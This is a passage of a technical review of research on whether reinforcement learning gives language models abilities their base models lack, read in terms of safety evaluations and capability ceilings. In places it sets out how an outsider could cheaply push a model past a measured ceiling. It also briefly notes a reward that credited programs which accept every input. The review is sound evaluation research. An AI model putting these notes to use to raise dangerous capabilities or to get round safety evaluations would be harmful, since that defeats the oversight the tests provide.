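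Changes to the training recipe also affected coverage. With 32 rollouts per problem instead of eight, the model scored higher at pass@128, although that run ended after 220 updates because computing resources were limited. Adding a small KL penalty left pass@1 about the same but lowered pass@128 considerably. This is surprising because no question's success rate falls at the theoretical optimum under such a penalty. To test whether the RL-trained model did worse than the base model only because its answers had become less varied, Yue and colleagues raised its temperature until its answers were as random as the base model's. Its scores improved slightly but remained lower.

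### Why distillation goes further

Distillation produced a different result. Yue and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with three models derived from it: an instruction-tuned version, the RL-trained Oat-Zero and a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model stayed ahead of the base model as k grew.

This shows that pass@k curves can detect an expansion. Otherwise, a critic could say that 7-billion-parameter models had reached the limit of what they could learn, or that the benchmarks had no solvable problems left. Yue and colleagues attribute the difference to where the solutions come from. During RL, nearly all of a model's samples follow patterns from pretraining, and answers that stray far from them are usually nonsense and earn no reward. A teacher's solutions can contain steps that the student would almost never have sampled.

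They add that a distilled model could be a better starting point for RL. An outsider who did this would begin RL from a model that already exceeded a ceiling measured on the base model. The teacher in this case, DeepSeek-R1, had gained much of its reasoning ability from RL on a far larger model.

### What changes inside the model

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, studied changes inside the model, which pass@k does not measure. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to something a person can recognise, such as an arithmetic sign. Autoencoders trained separately on different versions of a model number their features arbitrarily, which makes the versions hard to compare. Du and colleagues therefore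 trained one autoencoder on pooled activity from the starting model and all its RL checkpoints, then kept it fixed.

In the main run, on Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, most of the change was in about ten of 12,288 features, and it was largest near the model's output. RL strengthened features that responded to arithmetic signs, the edges of mathematical formulas and breaks between steps, and weakened features that responded to connecting phrases and to the objects and units in the problem. RL seemed mainly to change how the model laid out its work.

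Much of the measured gain also came from formatting. The reward required a correct answer inside a particular marker, and the starting model used that marker only 9.2% of the time. Du and colleagues graded every answer with and without this requirement. RL raised the score from 5.0% to 17.5% with the requirement, but only from 27.5% to 30.8% without it. When they added the strengthened features to the starting model's activity, without any RL, it scored 19.2% with the requirement and 33.3% without it. The differences between these scores and those from RL could be due to chance.

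They then asked whether RL had made any problems newly solvable. With a different model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, they found 29 GSM8K problems that it got wrong when always choosing the most likely token and got right after RL. When they sampled the base model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29. Its average success rate on them was 23.5% per attempt, so the result provides little evidence about problems that a base model solves once in 10,000 attempts, which are the ones a pre-release test would miss.

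Du and colleagues also tried putting worked examples in the base model's prompt. This raised its GSM8K score from 39.6% to 74.8%, nearly the 76.0% that the RL-trained model reached without examples. On the harder MATH-500, the examples raised its score from 36.0% to 45.2%, well short of the RL-trained model's 61.4%. A set of features involved in arithmetic was also harder to transfer. Removing these features from the RL-trained model cut its GSM8K score from 35.8% to 24.2%, but activating them in the base model recovered only about 6 of the roughly 34 points that RL had added. A tester who relied on prompting and activating features, without heavy sampling or training, would underestimate how well the model could do after RL on harder tasks.

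### Why RL can make solvable problems unsolvable

A model that learns to solve some problems doesn't have to forget others, so the shrinking coverage needs an explanation. Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, trace it to the way that training on one problem affects the rest. If the model trains on answer y to problem x, the effect on answer y′ to another problem x′ is approximately

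Δ ln π(y′|x′) ≈ η · K · A

A is the advantage of y, η is the learning rate, and K measures how similarly the model treats the two answers. K is the dot product of the gradients of their log-probabilities. Reinforcing y makes y′ more likely if K is positive and less likely if K is negative, even when y′ is correct.

Nguyen and colleagues tested which effect dominates by having the base model write four answers to each training problem and tracking how likely the correct ones remained during RL. They trained two Qwen2.5-Math models and a Llama model on about 40,000 mathematics problems. The correct answers became less likely as training went on, and the decline sped up. Average accuracy on four benchmarks kept rising, but pass@256 dropped below the base model's after about 300 updates.

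A model that assigns less probability to its old solutions hasn't necessarily lost an ability, because it may have switched to other correct solutions. But when Nguyen and colleagues compared pairs of checkpoints, larger drops in the probability of correct solutions were correlated with larger drops in pass@128.

Reinforcement learning tends to lower success rates less on problems that the base model already solves often, because those problems produce most of the training signal. GRPO learns from groups of rollouts that mix right and wrong answers. With eight rollouts per group, a problem with a 30% success rate produces a mixed group about 94% of the time, compared with only 4% for a problem with a 0.5% success rate. If updates on the first problem keep lowering the success rate on the second, the second produces even fewer successes and may stop contributing to training. Nguyen and colleagues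 call this a winner-take-all effect, and found that the usual safeguards, including a KL penalty, did not prevent it.

Their remedy is to train only on problems with a low success rate and to add a different penalty, which preserves the base model's existing behaviour. In a run on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, pass@k at high k improved throughout training, while it declined under ordinary GRPO. The experiment shows that the decline comes from the training recipe and that an outsider can avoid it, but it changed the problems and the penalty together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed. The decline may not matter to an outsider who wants one dangerous skill, because a model that loses the ability to solve geometry problems is no safer in biology.

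### Lucky answers

A model that samples a thousand answers may hit the right number by accident. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses have about a 64% chance of including the right one. Such luck helps the base model more, since its answers are more varied. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen et al., 2025) proposes a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an answer only if the reasoning behind it is also correct. Du and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues among the researchers who hold that RL does encourage correct reasoning.

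Yue and colleagues had anticipated the problem. They asked the base model to answer the AIME24 questions without any reasoning, and removed those it occasionally got right this way. On the 18 questions that remained, the curves looked much as before. They also read the solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved, those with a success rate below 5%:

| Hardest solved problems | Base or starting model: at least one valid solution | RL-trained model: at least one valid solution |
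|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 24 of 25 | 23 of 25 |
| AIME24, after filtering | 5 of 6 (a seventh was ambiguous) | 4 of 6 |
| Geometry with pictures | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |

So the base models did not reach their totals mainly by luck. But the AIME24 check covers too few problems to establish which model has the wider coverage. Programming is better evidence, because a program that passes every test is very unlikely to be a lucky guess, and the curves crossed there too. Still, the absence of lucky guesses doesn't guarantee that the starting model will catch up. Guessing is about as unlikely to succeed in specification writing, where a trained model solved 33 problems that its starting model had missed.

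Lucky answers in the base model's score raise the estimated ceiling, which for a safety tester is an error on the side of caution. But they also weaken the case for using a ceiling at all. If luck helped base models catch up with the models trained by reinforcement learning in mathematics, a ceiling that seems to hold there could fail on tasks where every step has to be right.

### Contaminated benchmarks and random rewards

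Most of these comparisons use Qwen models, whose pretraining data may include some benchmark questions. A memorised answer would eventually appear among hundreds of samples, making the base model seem to have an ability it lacks. The filter that Yue and colleagues applied to AIME24 would have kept questions with well-memorised answers, because it removed questions that the base model occasionally answered correctly without reasoning but kept those it often answered correctly that way, on the assumption that they were easy.

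Qwen models also appear to respond unusually to RL. *Spurious Rewards* (Shao et al., 2025) reports that the mathematics scores of Qwen models rose even when the rewards were random. A random reward carries no information about which answers are correct, so the gain must have come from something the model had learnt in pretraining. This fits the view that RL brings out existing abilities. It also makes Qwen a poor basis for general claims, because another base model may have fewer abilities for RL to bring out and may learn more during RL itself.

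Yue and colleagues also saw the crossing with LLaMA-3.1-8B, so it is not unique to Qwen. It also appeared on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark designed to avoid contamination. Memorisation therefore probably doesn't explain the whole pattern, but it could well affect the size of the margins. For this reason, the margins from public mathematics benchmarks don't carry over to dangerous tasks, for which a base model may have seen few or no worked solutions.

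### Small models and short runs

Nearly all the models in these comparisons have at most 32 billion parameters, and their developers used little computing power for RL compared with pretraining. Yue and colleagues wanted to test larger models, but the base model behind OpenAI's o1 is not public, and Qwen3-235B's training mixes RL with supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero by RL directly from a base model, but Yue and colleagues could run it at only about 50 tokens a second, too slow to generate hundreds of long answers per problem.

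They chose Magistral-Medium, a model of undisclosed size that the French company Mistral trained from its Mistral-Medium-3 using only RL. They rated it about as good as DeepSeek-R1 and close to the best reasoning models of the time. On the first attempt, it solved about seven more AIME24 problems and eight more AIME25 problems than its starting model. The gap narrowed steadily as the number of attempts allowed per problem (k) rose, until little or nothing remained. This suggests that the pattern isn't confined to small models, but the evidence comes from one pair of models and two short competitions. The starting model also only caught up, whereas smaller base models had clearly overtaken their RL-trained versions.

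The length of training is harder to dismiss. In the main experiment by Du and colleagues, the model seemed to stop improving, but this was because the schedule had gradually reduced the learning rate to almost zero. When they restarted training at a constant rate for another 2,000 updates, the share of correct answers in any format reached 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the starting model. They call this a modest but genuine improvement in reasoning. Only heavy sampling of the starting model on the additional problems could show whether any had become newly solvable. But a flat training curve can result from the training settings, so a developer shouldn't take it as the limit of what RL can do.

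Comparisons of released models cover only the RL runs that people happened to have done. Most of those runs were meant to raise single-attempt scores in mathematics or programming, and few were meant to make new problems solvable. Researchers making these comparisons also have to infer a base model's abilities from samples, whereas experimenters who lock a known ability behind a password know in advance that it is there. Yue and colleagues thought that better exploration, or multi-turn practice in an environment that responds to the model, might let RL extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model. They left open whether their finding would hold for RL on the scale of pretraining, and researchers have since begun to examine the effects of longer runs through question-by-question tests of ProRL.

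## Longer, broader and guided training runs

ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning), a 2025 paper by NVIDIA researchers, challenges the idea that RL can't take a model past its starting point. Its title claims that the method "expands reasoning boundaries". Yue and colleagues' own runs lasted at most 450 updates and used only mathematics problems, so their results could reflect too little training.

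ProRL started from a distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, so it isn't a test of a true base model. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version, ProRLv2, which trained for 3,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, instruction-following and Reasoning Gym, a collection of puzzles that a program can mark. At 512 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem, that is about 25 million rollouts, compared with about a million in the typical run described earlier.

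Several features were meant to keep such a long run productive. The training code discarded groups of rollouts that were all correct or all wrong, because their rollouts have zero advantage. It let each update raise a token's probability by a larger factor than it could lower it, so rare tokens could become more likely faster. It also periodically reset the reference model, so the KL penalty did not limit the total distance from the starting model.

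### Questions gained and lost

Wu and colleagues, some of whom had worked on ProRL, compared the ProRL model with its starting model question by question. They used 3,404 questions on mathematics, programming, science, factual recall, logic and language. Each model had up to 8,192 attempts at each mathematics question and up to 2,048 at each of the others.

| Version | Solved by both | Only by the starting model | Only by ProRL | By neither |
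|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL v1 | 2,400 | 163 | 36 | 805 |
| ProRL v2 | 2,388 | 175 | 48 | 793 |

Wu and colleagues stress that the losses outnumber the gains. But a safety ceiling fails if even one of the gained questions represents a dangerous ability. An outsider can also avoid the losses, since the original weights are still available and can handle whatever the trained model has forgotten.

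They tested six other pairs of models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, and found the same pattern. Every RL-trained model lost more questions than it gained, but each gained between 3 and 83. Total scores can hide these changes. On one set of language questions, a 7-billion-parameter model solved 12 questions before RL and 12 after, but only 10 were the same.

Some of the gains are probably due to chance. Suppose two models each solve a question once in 8,192 attempts on average. If both get 8,192 attempts, there is a 23% chance that only the second one solves it. Of the 48 questions that ProRL v2 gained, 39 were outside mathematics, where the test was weakest. A model that fails 2,048 times in a row could still have a success rate of about one in 700. Wu and colleagues also let the models choose only among the most likely tokens, which may have hidden some of the starting model's rarer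 solutions. Markers sometimes accept wrong answers, and over thousands of attempts even a rare mistake can make a question look solved.

The 36 and 48 are therefore counts of candidates, and resampling would show how many persist. When Yang resampled physics problems with apparent gains, few of the gains persisted, although those models had only eight attempts each.

Longer training did not steadily increase the number of questions the model could solve. Wu and colleagues followed a separate 300-step run from a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model, with 256 attempts per question. On one olympiad benchmark, the model at step 30 could solve 13 questions that the starting model could not, but had lost 22 that the starting model could solve. By step 300, it had gained 5 and lost 61 relative to the starting model. On two other benchmarks, coverage rose above its starting level during training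 but ended below it. A developer who tests only the final checkpoint of a trial run can therefore miss abilities that appeared earlier, while an outsider can save every checkpoint and use the best one for each task.

### Puzzles that ProRL had practised

The counts above leave out Reasoning Gym, which gives the best evidence of expansion. ProRL had trained on puzzles of this kind, and its developers had singled out some of them as especially hard for the starting model. Wu and colleagues tested them separately, with up to 16,384 attempts per question:

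| Task | Starting model, 1 attempt | ProRL, 1 attempt | Most attempts tested | Starting model at that number | ProRL at that number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dice probabilities | 0% | 18% | 8,192 | 100% | 100% |
| Graph colouring, hard set | 12% | 96% | 2,048 | 100% | 100% |
| Graph colouring, 20 vertices | 0% | 88.1% | 4,096 | 90.1% | 100% |
| Completing a row of digits (arc_1d) | 1.0% | 4.0% | 2,048 | 57.0% | 68.0% |
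| Planning how to move boxes (boxnet) | 2.4% | 9.7% | 16,384 | 34.5% | 49.2% |
| Counting animals' legs | 4% | 28% | 1,024 | 40% | 30% |

On the hard graph-colouring set, where the model must give connected points different colours, RL raised the single-attempt score from 12% to 96%. The base model and the RL-trained model both reached 100% within 2,048 attempts, so RL only made the model more reliable at puzzles it could already solve. The same happened on eight other tasks.

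On some of those tasks, the starting model needed far more attempts than most testers would run. It solved 54% of the dice problems within 2,048 attempts and needed 8,192 to solve them all. The ProRL model solved 82% within four attempts and all of them within 32. A tester who stopped at 2,048 would have concluded that nearly half of these problems were out of reach.

ProRL kept its lead on three tasks up to the largest number of attempts tested: the 20-vertex graphs, the rows of digits and the boxes. On the 20-vertex graphs, even whether the starting model could match ProRL's first-attempt score depended on how many attempts it got. ProRL scored 88.1% on its first attempt, while the starting model scored 40.6% with 1,024 attempts, 76.2% with 2,048 and 90.1% with 4,096. A ceiling set at 1,024 attempts would have been more than 47 points too low, even with a perfect selector.

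The exact crossing point is uncertain because the starting model's score rose by only 4 points between 512 and 1,024 attempts, then by 36 points between 1,024 and 2,048. On average, each extra attempt should find fewer new solutions than the one before, so the second rise, which covers twice as many extra attempts, should have been 8 points at most. Separate runs or differences in how the answers were processed might explain the jump. The score was still climbing at 4,096 attempts, so the starting model might have caught up with more attempts.

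Formatting explains part of ProRL's advantage in ordinary tests. The starting model often gave its answer in a form that the Reasoning Gym marker rejected, such as a fraction in the wrong notation. Wu and colleagues clarified the instructions and wrote code to convert such answers before marking, so the table shows the gaps that remain after this correction. They hypothesise that RL may have taught ProRL to combine operations that the starting model could already perform some of the time. Colouring a graph, for example, takes many small choices that must all be compatible, much like the 30-step task. They also say that some formatting differences may remain.

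### More rollouts for each problem

ProRL stopped improving after about 3,000 steps. Liu and colleagues argue that this plateau came from sampling too few answers to each problem, and that RL itself had not reached a limit. Their method, BroRL, continued training from the same checkpoint with 512 sampled answers per problem instead of 16.

They support this with a theorem that splits a single update's change in the total probability of correct answers into three effects. Raising the probability of sampled correct answers always increases this total, and so does lowering the probability of sampled wrong answers. The third effect, on unsampled answers, can go either way. Because probabilities must sum to 1, an update that raises some answers takes probability from others, which may include unsampled correct answers. This could be one reason why RL makes some solvable problems unsolvable.

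More rollouts leave fewer answers unsampled. For an answer with probability *p*, the expected size of the unsampled effect after *N* rollouts depends on

p² (1 − p)^N

The second factor is the chance that the answer never appears. Increasing the number of rollouts from 16 to 512 reduces this chance from 85% to 0.6% for an answer with a probability of 1%, but leaves it at 95% for an answer with a probability of 0.01%. So BroRL mainly protects and strengthens solutions that the model already finds fairly often. It also helps the model learn from rare ones, because a problem with a success rate of 0.1% produces at least one success in 40% of groups of 512, compared with 1.6% of groups of 16.

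The theorem covers one update to a single choice among tokens, while real training makes thousands of updates to long answers. Liu and colleagues checked it in a simulation with 128,000 possible tokens, of which 10,000 were correct. With enough rollouts, no correct token lost probability. But a random guess in that simulation is right about 8% of the time, so the simulation poorly represents problems that the starting model almost never solves.

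They then compared BroRL with continued ProRL training on the same hardware:

| Training after step 3,000 | Hours | Mathematics | Programming | Reasoning Gym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 61.69 | 52.00 | 61.29 |
| ProRL, 16 rollouts | 133.8 | 62.02 | 52.74 | 61.45 |
| BroRL, 512 rollouts | 122.8 | 62.85 | 53.48 | 62.82 |
| BroRL, 512 rollouts | 173.8 | 63.03 | 54.20 | 63.09 |

BroRL did better in less time, but the differences are small. Across more than 10,000 test problems, its single-attempt success rate was 0.33 percentage points higher than ProRL's after about 140 hours of training. This difference is very unlikely to be chance, but it doesn't show whether any problem became newly solvable. Showing that would have required comparing the models over hundreds or thousands of attempts per problem. Neither method made steady progress on a few benchmarks, and Liu and colleagues suggest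 that even 512 rollouts may be too few for the hardest problems.

The experiment is further evidence that a model can still improve after its performance plateaus. An outsider could have passed ProRL's plateau by changing one main setting and using 64 GPUs for about a week.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for larger RL budgets. It reports that the early part of an RL run can closely predict its later scores, but that different training methods level off at different scores, and a method that leads on a small budget can fall behind on a large one. A developer can therefore use a short run to forecast what one method will achieve, but not how much a better method would add.

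*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) finds that the best model size, batch size and learning rate follow predictable curves as computing power grows, which could spare outsiders much expensive trial and error. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds, in a controlled setting, that pretraining loss strongly predicts single-attempt scores after RL. Like the correlation between pass@k before and after RL, this relationship can help a developer forecast average results, but it doesn't establish a ceiling.

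### A few solutions from a teacher

Outsiders can train a model on data other than its own samples. Wu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the same set of about 103,000 mathematics problems, once with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and once with the RL algorithm DAPO. With 256 attempts per question, the SFT version gained at least as many solved questions as it lost on all six benchmarks, while the DAPO version lost more than it gained on four.

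The results for Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, show that a single-attempt test can be misleading about which training method lets a model solve more problems. DAPO scored higher on the first attempt (40.8%, against 36.0% for SFT), but with 256 attempts SFT led by 66.9% to 55.2%. SFT had gained 28 questions and lost 18, whereas DAPO had gained 12 and lost 34. An outsider who wants a model that can solve new problems might therefore start with SFT and then use RL to make it reliable.

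The curriculum method of Cai and colleagues alternates between training on a few teacher solutions and ordinary RL. To choose problems for the teacher, they draw 256 answers to each training problem with each of three random seeds, and average how many attempts the model being trained needs for its first success. In each of three rounds, an unnamed teacher model solves between 20 and 43 problems, some of which took the model more than 32 attempts and the rest of which it had not solved after 256. The RL stage then uses a range of problems chosen so that enough of them still produce some successes.

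They tried this on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested them on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. Average pass@256 rose by 9.8 percentage points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5 points. The starting models failed on 538 problems, counting a problem once for each model that failed it. After the curriculum, the models solved 226 of these but failed on 38 that they had previously solved.

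The starting models scored suspiciously low, which may partly explain why this expansion looks much larger than ProRL's. DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B solved only 15.2% of MATH500 problems on the first attempt, whereas an older distilled model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 85.0% in tests by Wu and colleagues. Something in the setup, such as a short limit on answers or an unsuitable prompt, probably held the newer model back. If so, some of the gain came from learning to give answers that the test would accept. The teacher was told to put the final answer in a box, so its solutions could have taught the required format along with any mathematics.

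Results for ordinary RLVR support the same conclusion. Without a teacher, it raised Qwen3-8B's pass@256 on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly more than the curriculum did. On MATH500, it lowered a LLaMA model's score from 73.6% to 55.4%. The average of −0.5 points hides these opposite results. Cai and colleagues also say that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct began with 86 unsolved problems, but its reported pass@256 scores imply 53.

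More sampling from the base model might have found some of the supposedly new solutions. The curriculum raised Qwen2.5-7B's pass@256 on AIME 2024 from 40.0% to 52.2%, but Yue and colleagues had found that the same base model could solve 76.7% of those questions in 1,024 attempts. The two tests used different settings, but the comparison suggests that 256 attempts in the curriculum study were far too few to reach the base model's limit.

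Even if the whole gain is real, RL may not have caused it. The teacher's solutions brought in information from outside the model, and they could have supplied methods that work on other problems. They can't simply have supplied the test answers, because each model saw at most 103 solutions over the three rounds, all to training problems. Cai and colleagues compared the full curriculum only with the starting model and ordinary RLVR. They didn't test the teacher's solutions without RL, or the curriculum without the teacher, so it's unknown how much each part contributed.

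For a release decision, how easily an outsider could produce the gain matters more than where it comes from. If about a hundred solutions are enough, an outsider could get them from a stronger model or pay experts to write them. This may be harder in a dangerous field, where a commercial model might refuse and few people have the knowledge. *CoScale-RL* (2026) describes a similar method, which collects more worked solutions to problems the model cannot solve until it starts to solve them, and then increases the number of rollouts. A ceiling based only on the model's own samples would not account for either method.

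### Agents that use tools

Most comparisons of models before and after RL use tasks where the model gives a single answer. An agent acts in steps, such as searching, reading the results and searching again, and can use what it learns to correct its later steps. In several studies from 2026, RL-trained agents stayed ahead of their starting models as the number of attempts grew, unlike most RL-trained models in the mathematics comparisons.

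*KARL* (2026) describes using RL to train GLM 4.5 Air, an open-weight model of about 106 billion parameters, to find and combine information. After three rounds of training, the best of two attempts scored higher than the best of 16 by the original model. The paper presents this as evidence that RL taught the model something new, but sharpening alone can produce the same pattern, and 16 attempts are far too few to distinguish the two explanations. If RL raises the success rate on every problem from 1% to 50%, two attempts will succeed 75% of the time, compared with 15% for 16 attempts by the original model, even though the original model could already solve every problem occasionally.

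*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* tested an agent trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, allowing 64 attempts per question and up to five rounds of searching in each attempt. The questions required successive searches, such as finding the name of a film's director and then the director's nationality. Within 64 attempts, the starting model solved 77 of 100 questions. The RL-trained model solved 81, including five that the starting model missed, and missed one that the starting model solved. On a single attempt, the RL-trained model did slightly worse, scoring 33.5% against the starting model's 36.3%.

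The paper concludes that RL expanded the agent's abilities, but five questions are weak evidence. If gains and losses were equally likely, six changes would include at least five gains about 11% of the time. Each of the two models also solved three mathematics questions that the other missed, although the training included no mathematics, so a few apparent gains can arise without relevant practice. A model with a 1% success rate on a question fails all 64 attempts more than half the time. No test of this size can show expansion by the paper's definition, which assumes unlimited attempts.

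Its analysis of the agent's behaviour suggests reweighting. RL mostly made the agent better at turning what it had found into a correct answer. The agent did not use longer chains of searches than the starting model. SFT on the same 200 training problems gained three of the two-step questions and lost seven, and it cut the variety of searches by about two-thirds. Wu and colleagues found that SFT widened a model's coverage in mathematics, but this result shows that worked examples don't always do so. The examples here came from a template built on the dataset's annotations, which may have taught the agent one narrow way to search.

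*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found that RL-trained agents had a lasting advantage over the starting model on four benchmarks, covering programming, tool use, databases and a grid game in which the player must avoid holes in the ice. The RL-trained agents were well ahead when allowed many turns, but with few turns the gap shrank, and on some tasks the starting model did better.

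To find out why, Zhu and colleagues placed both versions of a four-billion-parameter model in the same situations and compared their next actions. The RL-trained version chose the better action in only 46.8% of situations in programming and 42.8% in the game, so RL had not improved its individual decisions overall. But when the researchers inserted a wrong action first, the RL-trained version chose the better next step about two-thirds of the time. From there, it completed 38.5% of the programming tasks, compared with 22.9% for the starting model, and 51.3% of the games, compared with 38.6%.

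They also measured how likely the starting model would have been to write what the RL-trained agent wrote. The starting model gave individual actions fairly ordinary probabilities. But over a whole successful attempt at a task in a computer terminal, the two models' log-probabilities differed by about 228 nats, which means the RL-trained model was about 10^99 times more likely to produce that exact sequence. Success itself did not become 10^99 times more likely, because an agent can usually complete a task through a vast number of different sequences. But the result shows how small changes at each step can add up to behaviour that nobody would see by sampling the starting model.

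A tester who gives the starting model a thousand short attempts may therefore miss what RL could add over long ones. The test should allow at least as many turns as an outsider would use, and should vary the limit to see whether performance is still rising. It can also start the model from positions where something has already gone wrong and measure how often it recovers, since RL has been able to improve low recovery rates. Long attempts are expensive, so a budget that covers thousands of answers to a mathematics problem may cover only a few dozen attempts by an agent. This makes the sampling test least sensitive on the kind of task where these studies suggest RL adds most.

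## Controlled tasks the starting model cannot do

Researchers can't be sure from public benchmarks what a model knew before RL, because it may have memorised some of the answers. Some therefore invent new tasks, whose solutions can't appear in the pretraining data. They can also teach the model the component skills themselves, so they know which ones it has when RL begins.

Invented tasks also let researchers study hard problems separately, because they can generate problems that the starting model practically never solves. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, argue that comparisons on mixed benchmarks create a "reranking illusion". If the base model can already solve most of the problems given enough attempts, RL has little left to add, and the two models' curves will meet even if the model could learn something new from RL on harder problems.

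### An invented programming language

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) built a collection of such problems called DELTA. Some of its tasks come from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which the player builds a factory that sorts robots by the coloured tape they carry. Sun and colleagues turned the game into a small programming language with instructions for removing a colour from the front of the tape and adding one to the end. In HAS, the family of problems they studied most, a program must accept a robot only if its tape contains a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

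RL started from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model with four billion parameters, which solved none of the HAS problems within 128 attempts. After RL on 742 training problems, it solved 100% of the test problems. The result depended on the reward. A program runs on several test robots, so it can earn partial credit for handling some of them correctly, and Sun and colleagues compared three ways of using this:

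| Reward | Result |
|---|---|
| All or nothing: 1 if the program passes every test, otherwise 0 | No progress |
| Partial credit: the share of tests passed | Early gains that levelled off after about 100 steps, with under 0.01% of programs fully correct |
| Partial credit first, then all or nothing | Under 1% fully correct for about 450 steps, then a sudden rise to nearly 100% |

The all-or-nothing reward failed because all the advantages are zero when every rollout in a group is wrong. With partial credit, two wrong programs can earn different rewards, so the model has something to learn from. But partial credit can also reward programs that are no closer to a solution. For example, a program that accepts every robot passes all the tests in which the robot should be accepted. This may be why partial credit stopped helping after a while.

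Sun and colleagues call the sudden rise grokking, a term earlier researchers used when small networks memorised their training examples and only much later learned to generalise. The model probably wrote some correct programs before the rise. Each step used 768 rollouts, so 450 steps produced about 346,000 programs. If even 0.01% were correct, the all-or-nothing reward would have reinforced about 35 successes. A developer who stopped a trial run after 400 steps would have seen a success rate near zero and might have concluded that RL could not teach the skill.

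This is a much stronger counterexample than ProRL's graph-colouring result. At a budget of 128 attempts, both the solvability claim and the score claim fail by the widest possible margin. A larger budget might have changed that. If each of the 100 test problems had 128 attempts, the starting model failed 12,800 times. That makes an average success rate above about 1 in 4,300 unlikely, but the rate could still be 1 in 10,000. At that rate, 8,192 attempts at each problem, the number Wu and colleagues allowed for mathematics questions, would have solved more than half of the problems. A safety tester therefore shouldn't treat 128 attempts as a large number, as Sun and colleagues do.

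The same recipe failed on a harder Manufactoria family called PREPEND. Partial credit rose a little and levelled off, and the model never wrote a fully correct program. Practice on easier families could replace partial credit, but only if it was relevant. Training on problems about recognising repeated patterns prepared the model for HAS, but training on similarly difficult problems that treated the colours as binary digits did not. An outsider trying to teach a model a new skill may therefore have to try several routes. Each attempt is affordable for a small organisation, since 1,000 steps took about three days on 16 H100 GPUs.

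Sun and colleagues also tested how far new skills carry over to other problems. They trained the same model to write programs that simulate balls bouncing inside polygons, using 1,000 basic problems for each of six skills, such as handling a rotating container or gravity. The success rate was 70–85% on new basic problems, 50–75% on slightly harder ones and below 10% on hard ones. On problems that combined two skills, the model reached 60–70%, up from almost zero before RL. It remained near zero on special cases that needed a different kind of solution, such as a ball that repeats the same path forever. The averages come from four runs, so they don't show whether the starting model could have solved the combined problems with heavy sampling.

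These experiments may help explain why the long, general-purpose runs described earlier made so few problems newly solvable. Sun and colleagues point out that a single family of hard problems can need hundreds of steps of concentrated training, and a run on a large mixture rarely revisits one family often enough. Someone who wants a model to have a single dangerous skill has no reason to train it on a mixture.

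### Shortcuts absent from pretraining

Qwen3-4B-Instruct had already gone through instruction tuning, and its full training data are not public. Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) avoided both complications in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* by pretraining a small model from scratch. They trained it on strings of letters that changed one step at a time under fixed rules, such as replacing "dff" with "b". During RL, the model had to shrink a long string to a single letter within 256 tokens. It earned a reward if it ended on the right letter and wrote its steps in the right format, even if some steps broke the rules.

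The problems had five levels of difficulty, and above the easiest level a solution in single steps exceeded the token limit. With 1,024 attempts per problem, the base model solved 10 of 16 problems at the easiest level and none of the 32 at the two hardest. After RL on only the three easier levels, the model could reliably solve problems at the two hardest levels within 16 attempts.

Since Abdulsalam and colleagues knew all the rules, they could check every step the model wrote. The model first got better at single steps. After about 5,000 updates, it began merging consecutive steps more often, turning "bae" directly into "a" instead of writing "bc" in between. By about update 12,500, these shortcuts, which did not appear in the pretraining data, outnumbered the single steps.

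The model could have learnt to cheat instead, because the reward did not penalise breaking the rules. A version trained to imitate its own successful answers did write many invalid steps. Imitation copies every step of a successful answer, including invalid steps that did not prevent success. GRPO also learns from failures, so it makes a step less likely if it is more common in failed answers to a problem than in successful ones.

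Much of the difficulty came from the 256-token limit. With more room, the base model might have solved some of the hard problems one step at a time, though it solved only 10 of the 16 that did fit within the limit. The experiment is therefore better evidence that RL can produce methods absent from pretraining than that it can solve problems the base model could not solve at any length. Abdulsalam and colleagues report a similar result for Qwen3-4B, an existing language model, on simplifying logic circuits. After RL, the model needed only 16 attempts to find valid shortened solutions that the starting model rarely found in 1,024. Since the starting model did sometimes find them, RL may partly have sharpened an existing ability.

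### Whether practice on the parts teaches the whole

Merging steps is one way of combining skills. Researchers disagree about whether RL can teach a model to combine skills it has only used separately. The answer matters for a safety test because many dangerous tasks consist of individually ordinary steps.

In *OMEGA*, Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025) used RL to train Qwen models on separate mathematical skills, such as finding the greatest common divisor of two integers and finding the roots of a polynomial. They then tested the models on problems that needed both skills, such as finding the greatest common divisor of two polynomials. RL helped much less with these combined problems than with harder versions of the training problems. It helped little or not at all when the test required a new approach. For example, some training problems could be solved case by case, while the test problems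 required counting all the possibilities and subtracting the invalid ones.

Yuan and colleagues suggest that the models in *OMEGA* did not learn to combine skills because their training never rewarded it. To test this idea, they wrote 25 functions that transform strings, for example by removing the vowels, and gave them meaningless names such as func_16. They taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct what each function does through about 116,000 worked examples. They then hid the definitions and trained the model further in different ways, using only some of the functions. The test problems nested the remaining functions inside one another:

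| Further training | Two functions | Three functions |
|---|---|---|
| RL on single functions | Below 25% | Near zero |
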